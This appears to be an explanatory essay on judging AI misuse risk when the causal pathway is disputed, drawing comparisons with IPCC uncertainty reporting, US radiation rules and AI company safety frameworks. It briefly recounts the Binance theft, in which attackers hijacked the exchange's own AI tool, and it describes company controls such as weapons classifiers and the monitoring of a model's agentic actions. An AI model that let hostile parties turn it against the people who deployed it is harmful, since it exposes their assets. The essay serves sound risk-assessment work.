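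The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how hard it can be to tell what AI contributed to even a single attack. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

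If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI makes attackers more capable. It points to a different pathway, in which AI adds to the harm because the victim has installed it and given it access to something valuable. Neither an uplift trial comparing attackers with and without a chatbot nor a risk model that varies only the attackers' abilities would capture this pathway. It is also unclear how much of the loss to attribute to AI, since a patient state-backed group might have found another way in.

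| Theory of how AI adds to harm | What it predicts | Evidence from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get new methods | Attacks unlike earlier ones | The UK centre saw nothing novel |
| Novices become capable | More people carrying out familiar attacks | Consistent, but nobody has counted the attackers |
| Existing groups do more | More familiar attacks from the same people | Consistent, with the same gap |
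| Victims' own AI tools are a way in | Break-ins through those tools | Binance, on Segal's account |

### When models and attacks change together

The main difficulty with records like these, according to Murray and colleagues, is that AI models keep improving while the number and type of attacks keep changing, so it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI capability. A rise that begins in September could be due to a model released that month, to one released in the spring that criminals took until September to learn to use, or to something unrelated to AI. They advise tracking the best open models and the best closed ones separately, because people can use them for different things.

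Closed and open models also leave different evidence of misuse. A company that runs a closed model can search its logs for misuse, as Anthropic did when it studied 832 cases. When an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, no company has such logs, so investigators usually have to infer the use of AI from the attack itself, for example from its speed or the style of its code. If attackers move from closed to open models, the misuse that companies record could fall while total misuse rises.

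Defenders are changing as well. If they start using AI to detect intrusions, they will find more of them, so reports can rise even if attacks don't. If AI also helps them block attacks, the number of successful break-ins can stay flat while attempts rise sharply. Counting attempts and successes separately would help with the second problem. The first is harder to correct because earlier figures leave out intrusions that nobody noticed at the time.

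### What an absence of attacks can show

Biology, by contrast, has almost no events to explain. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years still sets an upper limit on the risk. A model that put the chance of a deliberate epidemic at 20 per cent a year would be hard to defend after twenty years without one, since such a run would have only about a 1 per cent chance under that model.

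The limit is too loose to help with the estimates that people dispute. Righetti, for example, estimated the risk at 0.15 per cent a year without advanced AI and about 1 per cent with it. The chance of three years without an epidemic would be 99.6 per cent at the lower figure and 97 per cent at the higher one, so three such years would be almost no evidence either way. To reject a risk of 1 per cent a year at the usual 95 per cent level, an assessor would need about 300 years without an epidemic. The years before capable chatbots existed can't count towards that total, because the assessor is estimating the current risk.

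The absence of attacks also fits both main explanations for it, lack of intent and lack of capability. Failed attempts would be more informative, because they would show that someone intended an attack and where the work went wrong. But few attempts are known, and governments may keep the details of others secret.

For biological misuse, the most useful evidence is likely to come from the separate steps, as it did for the liner. The engineers could study how melt spreads and cools without waiting for a core to melt at Peach Bottom, and biologists can likewise study how novices perform at the bench with harmless organisms. The comparison fails at the first step of the pathway, because no laboratory experiment can measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

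## Reporting a disputed pathway and acting on it

Assessors usually have to report while experts still dispute how the harm would come about, and companies and governments have to act on those reports. Climate scientists have a method for publishing results when the mechanism is disputed. Radiation regulators have spent decades making rules from a dose-response curve whose lower end nobody can measure.

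### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors describe how sure they are on two separate scales. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules, and the IPCC used the same approach in its sixth assessment. *Likelihood* is a probability expressed in words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
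| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

*Confidence* runs from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as a probability. Low confidence in a finding means the evidence is weak or experts disagree, but the finding may still be true.

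They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows. Half of the reactor liner panel was certain the liner would fail, and half was certain it would hold. "About as likely as not" would have matched the panel's average but hidden the disagreement, which "low agreement" would have described accurately.

Two other parts of the guidance are useful when experts dispute a mechanism. Authors should judge a conditional finding separately from its condition, since they can be very sure that B follows from A but very unsure whether A is true. They should also be no more precise than the evidence allows. If they know only the direction of an effect, they should report that and explain why they don't expect the opposite. SaferAI's result that expected damage rose in seven of nine cyber scenarios is closer to a finding about direction than to a reliable figure.

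The likelihood words are less useful for rare catastrophes. Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic with and without advanced AI both count as "exceptionally unlikely", so a report that used only the words would hide a sevenfold increase. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers where authors have them.

### Two ranges for the sea

Scientists understand fairly well how much the oceans expand as they warm, but they know much less about how fast the Antarctic ice sheet could break up. In one disputed process, tall ice cliffs at the coast collapse under their own weight and expose taller cliffs behind them, which then collapse too. If this happens on a large scale, the sea could rise much faster than most ice-sheet models predict.

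The IPCC's 2021 report left such processes out of its main projections and published a second set that included them. The second set drew on a structured expert elicitation and a model in which ice cliffs collapse. The table gives sea-level rise in metres above the 1995–2014 average.

| Emissions and year | Main range (medium confidence) | With disputed ice-sheet processes (low confidence) |
|---|---|---|
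| Low, 2100 | 0.32 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.79 |
| Very high, 2100 | 0.63 to 1.01 | 0.63 to 1.60 |
| Very high, 2150 | 0.98 to 1.88 | 0.98 to 4.82 |

The IPCC added that, with very high emissions, it could not rule out a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 or 5 metres by 2150.

A single blended range would have hidden from planners that the dispute affects only the upper end, and that it makes little difference by 2100 if emissions are low but a very large one by 2150 if they are very high. Someone building a seafront car park can reasonably use the main range, while someone designing a flood barrier to last a century can check whether engineers could raise it later. If scientists learn more about ice cliffs, they can revise the second column without changing the first.

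Reporting the ranges this way also makes planning harder. The main ranges are "likely" ranges, which leave up to a third of the probability outside them, and the IPCC gave no probability for the low-confidence ranges. An engineer weighing the cost of a higher barrier against the damage it would prevent needs that missing probability and has to get it from somewhere else. Many readers will also take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" and plan for the main range alone. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly anticipated this by reserving low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and asking authors to explain why they included them.

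An AI misuse assessment could use the same layout, giving one range for pathways with reasonable evidence and another that adds the disputed ones. None seems to have done so. The split would be harder to make than it was for sea level, because in biology the best-supported part of the pathway is a few laboratory tasks, which don't pose a risk by themselves.

### A straight line through missing data

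High doses of radiation cause cancer, and among survivors of the atomic bombs the risk rises in proportion to the dose. The disputed part of the curve is at low doses. Under the *linear no-threshold* model, or LNT, the line continues straight down to zero:

extra risk = slope × dose

A common estimate of the slope is about 5 extra cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive one rem (a US unit of dose, equal to 10 millisieverts). If ten million people each receive a hundredth of a rem, the linear model predicts 50 deaths. The number is zero if doses that small are harmless. A better estimate of the slope would not settle which is right, because the doubt is about the shape of the curve.

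Counting cancer deaths can't easily settle the dispute either. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to the NRC's July 2026 proposal for new radiation rules. With the slope above, one rem would raise that to 20.05 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about ten million people who had received the dose and ten million who hadn't, with no difference between the groups in smoking or diet. At ten rem they would need about 100,000 in each group.

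Supporters of the straight line point out that a single track of radiation can damage DNA and that cells don't repair all such damage perfectly. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than one rem. The limit for workers is five rem a year, so even if a threshold exists, it may not protect a worker whose dose is near the limit.

Critics of the linear model point to evidence that cells repair damage and adapt to low doses. Some claim that low doses are good for people, a theory called *hormesis*. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to abandon the model, partly on these grounds, and it rejected them in 2021. One NRC commissioner wrote that the agency should not weaken its limits "without convincing scientific evidence that low doses of radiation are not harmful". That standard puts the burden of proof on those who want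 looser rules. If supporters of the current limits had to prove that low doses are harmful, the same lack of data would have supported loosening the rules.

### What the United States reconsidered

A regulator can infer from the model that lower doses are safer, but not how much anyone should spend to lower them. For about fifty years the NRC dealt with this by setting limits and also requiring companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It has valued avoiding one person-rem (one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two people) at $5,200. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that comes to about $10 million for each death avoided.

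In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The agency published its proposal on 15 July 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says it could be the most significant change to these standards since 1991.

The NRC acknowledged the linear model's weaknesses at very low doses but kept it, having found no alternative with enough scientific support to base rules on. It also rejected a pure pass-or-fail limit for cancer, because scientists have not agreed on any dose below which the risk disappears. But it proposed to drop ALARA, arguing that companies had often kept reducing very small doses "without a reasonable stopping point", partly because they feared enforcement. It would instead require precautions that become stronger in steps as doses rise towards the limit. The chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second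 rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

Opponents accept the NRC's science but reject its conclusion. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that if no dose is free of risk, companies should keep reducing doses below the limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, raises the question of whether doses could rise towards the limits, which the proposal would not change. When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July, it described the limits as well below levels with known health effects. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the NRC itself says that effects at low doses are very hard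 to detect.

The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which is little for an industry with more than ninety reactors. The estimate excludes benefits that the agency could not quantify. The American Institute of Physics reported that final rules were due in November 2026, but no final version of this rule seems to have appeared by early December.

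Both sides of this argument use the same curve but disagree about what companies should have to do. Experts on AI misuse could likewise agree about tacit knowledge and still disagree about safeguards.

### What AI frameworks require about pathways

AI companies mostly act on thresholds. A company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and adds safeguards if a model has it. The choice of capability depends on a theory of how the harm would happen.

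OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests for tracking a capability. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. "Plausible" means that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. One pathway is enough, and the company doesn't have to describe rival accounts of it. The "measurable" test favours pathways that evaluators can test, so it could leave out help with secrecy or organising a covert programme. OpenAI can put areas it understands less well into a separate research category.

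In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It then sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm by those paths.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The first concerns help for people with basic technical training. A model meets the second if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose knowledge is "currently the primary barrier" to new weapons. The second threshold therefore depends on a disputed claim, that lack of expertise is the main thing stopping attackers. If the main barrier is instead materials, secrecy or a lack of intent, a model could meet the threshold without adding much risk. The threshold could also miss a model that adds risk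 mainly by helping attackers keep their work secret.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must describe its threat models, the evidence about its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Any outside reviewers must state where they disagree with the company's main claims, so they can put a rival theory of the harm on record. But outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

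The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, has more demanding written requirements. Signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk, build risk models from them, and estimate, in numbers or words, how probable and severe the harm would be. They also set a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, as reactor engineers do. The Code does not require them to model the same scenario in more than one way, so a company could comply by using a single causal structure.

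These duties go beyond what companies had been publishing. Touzet and colleagues point out that most published estimates measure only what a model can do, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model rather than a measure of risk.

### Persuasion, in and out

The organisations differ most over persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework but removed it in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem in other ways, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

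| | Biology | Cyber attack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threshold | Threshold | None since April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold since September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Two thresholds | None of its own | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Named risk | Named risk | Named risk |

New evidence probably doesn't explain the difference, because the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots came out after OpenAI's decision. The criteria may explain more. Persuasion is easy to measure, but a slow loss of trust in genuine evidence is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible, so it could fail to qualify under OpenAI's five tests however large it became. Google DeepMind's approach covers severe harm without requiring it to arrive quickly. OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU, because the Code lists it as a systemic risk.

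### Acting without proof

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to use its lighter safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous thresholds. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, which included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers that block requests related to weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic training to make biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could. It had ruled out such help for every earlier model.

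OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it classified ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. In August 2026 it did the same for cyber risk, at a higher level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without human help, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

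In each case the company was unsure whether the model had a capability. The companies had already answered the separate question of whether the capability would lead to harm when they wrote their thresholds. A reader who hears that a company "can't rule out" a biological threshold may think the company has assessed the chance of an attack.

Ruling out high risk has since become harder. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's explanation for rewriting its policy in February 2026, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass the readily available biology tests, but the evidence is too weak to make a strong public case that the risk is high. Anthropic (2026) reported the same difficulty with a different threshold, for AI that automates AI research. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it wrote that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming harder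 and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Anthropic now recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself if its competitors don't. It still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

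### For and against "cannot rule out"

The case for acting on doubt is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. A company that adds unnecessary safeguards annoys some biologists and spends some money, and it can remove them later. A company that wrongly leaves them out may contribute to an epidemic. Righetti's figures give a sense of the scale. He valued the added harm from AI that passes both of his tests at about $100 billion a year. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model is that capable, and that safeguards would remove half of the added harm. The expected benefit is then

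0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion a year

which is probably far more than the safeguards cost. The 5 per cent and the half are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if attackers could switch to another company's model.

The main objection is that almost any capable model meets this standard, because no test can prove that a model is harmless. If 50 novices tried a task with a model's help and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Even the much larger Active Site trial could not rule out that chatbots more than doubled the completion rate. If every new model triggers the same response, nobody can use the test to tell which models are dangerous. Safeguards also have drawbacks that add up, since a classifier that blocks dangerous questions will also block some legitimate research. The NRC similarly complained that ALARA sounded reasonable but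 no longer had a stopping point.

The objection is strongest when readers need to judge whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost, because "we cannot rule it out" gives no probability. In the arithmetic above, if the company put the chance at 0.1 per cent instead of 5, the expected benefit would fall from $2.5 billion to $50 million a year. The company could truthfully use the phrase in both cases.

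One reply is that the standard did distinguish between models for a time. Anthropic ruled out the threshold for its models before Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI placed earlier models below "Critical" for cyber security. This reply gets weaker as models improve, because a test that every new model fails no longer distinguishes between them. Failing every new model may be right if they are all more dangerous, but the test can't show that they are.

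Another reply is that the rule affects how well a company tests its model. If the company must add safeguards until it can rule out a danger, it has a reason to run better tests, because weak ones cost it money. That reason disappears if it needs to act only once someone has demonstrated the danger, since weak tests then save it money. The first rule is therefore safer when the company that designs the tests also profits from the model. But someone else has to be able to examine the tests, or the company could declare a danger ruled out on weak evidence. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the evaluations behind its thresholds.

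The objection also matters less when the response is mild. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4, and most users could work as before. A doubt may be enough to justify adding a classifier but not withholding the model. The NRC's proposed steps for radiation similarly add precautions as the dose rises. AI companies roughly follow the same idea with a few levels, but they have no agreed unit comparable to the rem for measuring where a model falls on the scale.

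Some measures also reduce the risk under several theories. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting, experts recommended layers of defence: model safeguards, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and better outbreak detection and response. Some participants called the ability to spot warning signs early "no-regret" because it helps in many scenarios. Detecting an outbreak quickly is useful whether the attacker was a novice with a chatbot, a trained scientist or a state. It would also help with a natural epidemic, so it may be worth paying for even if AI adds no risk.

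Calling measures such as biological detection and DNA screening "no-regret" is a little optimistic. The US BioWatch programme, which was meant to detect biological attacks on cities, often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, and people lost trust in it. DNA screening helps only if the attacker has to order DNA. But a government can adopt these measures while experts are still arguing about tacit knowledge, because the case for them doesn't depend on ruling out any pathway.

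A company that takes precautions against an uncertain risk also needs a way to decide when to end them. The NRC commissioner named the kind of evidence that would justify looser rules, though no study is likely to supply it soon. When OpenAI announced its precautions for Astra, it described the controls in some detail but did not name a test result that would allow it to relax them.
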